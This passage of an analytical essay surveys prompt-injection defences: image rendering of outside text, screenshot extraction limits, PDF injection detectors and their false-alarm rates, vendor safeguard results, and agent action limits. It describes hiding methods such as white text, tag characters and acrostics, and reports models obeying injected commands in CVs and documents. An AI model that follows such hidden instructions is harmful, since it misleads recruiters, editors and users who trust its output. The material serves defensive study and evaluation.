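A stronger way to mark outside text is to turn it into an image. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) extract the text, draw all of it in black on white, and give the model that image, while the user's request stays as text. The model can then read the candidate's white line, but models are less used to following instructions in images. When six models received contradictory instructions, one as text and one in an image, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the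 image. They followed either kind nearly every time when it appeared alone.

The researchers tested ten models with fixed attacks in documents the user supplied and in material that agents fetched with their tools. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each of six of these models.

| Model | Document as text | Document as picture | Agent, text | Agent, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
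| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 41.5 |

The fixed attacks made some models look safer than they were. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded against Haiku on documents 98.2% of the time with plain text and 10.7% when the text was drawn as a picture. Drawing the text still greatly reduced the success rate, but not to the zero shown in the table.

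Turning every tool result into a picture also makes exact work harder. On a software-repair test, the share of problems that Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini solved fell by 9 to 10 percentage points, though Kimi-K2.6 did as well as before. On customer-service tasks, scores fell by about two points at most.

### Errors in reading screenshots

Unlike a fresh drawing of the text, a screenshot of the original page leaves out most hidden text, though not instructions in plain sight.

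Extracting text from images is less reliable than reading text directly. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for agents that work from screenshots, adjusts an image's brightness because weak contrast makes text hard to extract. Extraction can therefore miss pale grey text, whether it is a legitimate footnote or an attacker's instruction.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 191 documents, each presented as text and as page images, in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* On the original questions about the documents, the models' scores with images were 93% to 102% of their scores with text. On questions that required combining two passages, scores with images fell to 62% of the text score for Qwen3-VL-8B and 89% for GPT-5-nano, while the other four models lost little or nothing.

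The protection from images depended on the injected command. Qwen followed a command to add a line to its answer 74% of the time when the command was in text and 5% when it was in an image. For a command to replace the whole answer, the rates were 99% and 78%. Larger type and sharper images made Qwen more likely to follow injected commands, while coarse images made it worse at answering legitimate questions. Poor legibility therefore explains some of the protection, but not all of it, because models often transcribed commands correctly without following them.

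The remaining protection may not last. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on harmless instructions in pictures weakened this protection, and companies that want their models to operate computers by looking at the screen have a reason to do that kind of training.

### Detectors and false alarms

A classifier looks for wording typical of an injection, so it can catch a command whether or not a person can see it. But most classifiers examine a PDF only after an extractor has removed the evidence that anyone hid the text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measured the effect on 2,919 test files, 973 of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of those 973. The published scores imply that it also raised about 40 false alarms among the 1,946 harmless files.

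A detector that also examined the PDF's drawing commands missed only two hidden instructions but wrongly flagged 78 harmless files, or 4% of them. Half the harmless files were decoys made from the same documents as the injected files. The detector's accuracy on the decoys implies that they caused nearly all the false alarms, which puts its false-alarm rate at about 8% on decoys and close to zero on untouched documents.

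Even a low rate matters when attacks are rare. If p is the share of files with a hidden instruction, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless files that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

About one in 1,400 of the résumés from hireEZ had a hidden instruction. At that frequency, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 4% would give a recruiter about 56 false alarms for each genuine case. With PhantomLint's rate of 0.092%, the recruiter would get slightly more than one false alarm per genuine case. Neither false-alarm rate was measured on résumés, so these figures are illustrations rather than predictions of a recruiter's workload.

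The test files were artificial one-page documents, and the detector did worse on some hiding methods missing from its training. When instructions were spelled out as acrostics, it usually gave the injected file a lower score than the matching harmless one. A simpler program that used only the words in each file got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rightly discount that result because the program had learned to recognise markers left by the software that made the files.

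Classifiers can also miss hidden text that contains no command, such as a list of invented skills. Some are less effective in languages other than English, as the Bangla tests showed.

### Training and layered defences

Training the model to treat documents as data doesn't depend on how an instruction was hidden, but the model still has to recognise which text is an instruction from an outsider. Howard's hidden algebra problem got past both assistants.

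Google combines training with several other defences in Workspace, its suite of office products. Gavish describes fixed rules that clean up web links, restrict which tools an agent may use in sequence, and require users to confirm actions. Google also uses classifiers, language models instructed to spot attacks, and further training of Gemini. Software generates variations on each newly discovered attack, some for retraining and others for testing.

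Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and off. This is a good design because it shows what each layer adds. But the April 2026 post gives no success rates or false-alarm rates, so a customer can't tell which layers stop the most attacks or how often they interrupt legitimate requests.

The table shows Anthropic's published figures for the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Claude as a browser agent. The company's attack program adapted to the model and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

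| Model | Model alone | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. For comparison, Willison (2025) quotes a 23.6% attack success rate from Anthropic's August 2025 tests of its browser agent, before the company added protections.

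The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could still be about 2%, even if the scenarios are typical of what attackers will try. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

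The same model can also be much weaker in one setting than in another. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, that chance would have reached 86% after only ten, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. These tests cover prompt injection in general and don't show whether hidden text works better or worse than visible text.

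### Limits on what the agent can do

Saxton writes that a model's own refusal is "a behaviour, not a control". In his system, only one kind of agent may read web pages, and its tools can't change anything. If any other agent does read a page, a separate program blocks every attempt to write a file, send a message or run a command for the rest of that run. The program checks each action before it happens, and the wording of the page can't affect the result.

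Saxton replays a set of recorded actions after every change to his settings to check that the program still blocks what it should. Each action is slightly delayed because it has to wait for another program to start. The loss of convenience is greater, because an agent under this rule could not read an online invoice and then email it to the accounts department in the same run, even if its owner wanted it to.

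Such limits work against white text, tag characters and Swahili commands alike. They don't stop a model from giving a false answer, so Saxton's reader could still have told him that the £52 subscription was free.

Asking the user to confirm important actions is less restrictive than banning them, but it relies on the user noticing what is wrong. People who are asked too often will approve requests without reading them. With the October invoices, even a careful user could have seen a request to forward a bill to accounts payable as ordinary business. The user might also approve an outgoing message without seeing private details written in tag characters. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends showing invisible characters in generated code and database queries, and requiring explicit confirmation before the system produces them. Doing the same for email, and showing the recipient's full address, would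 also make sense.

### Whether hiding matters

Anyone setting a security budget could reasonably treat concealment as a secondary problem. GPT-4o followed the same line in white and in black, and Qwen obeyed commands that were plainly visible in page images. More than a third of the prompts that Unit 42 recorded on websites were also visible. When an agent reads thousands of pages overnight and no one is monitoring it, an attacker gains little by hiding the text. If that agent can send money, removing white text and tag characters from its input leaves the main danger in place, while a spending limit reduces the loss from every kind of injection.

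This argument is right for agents with such powers, but less convincing for systems that only give advice. A CV screener may have no tools, and a chatbot that reviews papers needs none to mislead an editor. The harm comes from the score or review that the user asked for, so restricting the system's actions can't prevent it.

Removing hidden text from a CV lets people review the model's input properly again. If the model receives only the text visible on the page, a recruiter who reads the CV can see everything that might have influenced its score.

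Human review can also deter people without covering every file. Suppose a recruiter personally reads one CV in 20. A candidate who has to write the request for a top score in visible text has a 5% chance of being caught with each application. Over 30 applications under the same conditions, the chance of being caught at least once is 79%. If the request is in white text, the recruiter could miss it even after reading every CV.
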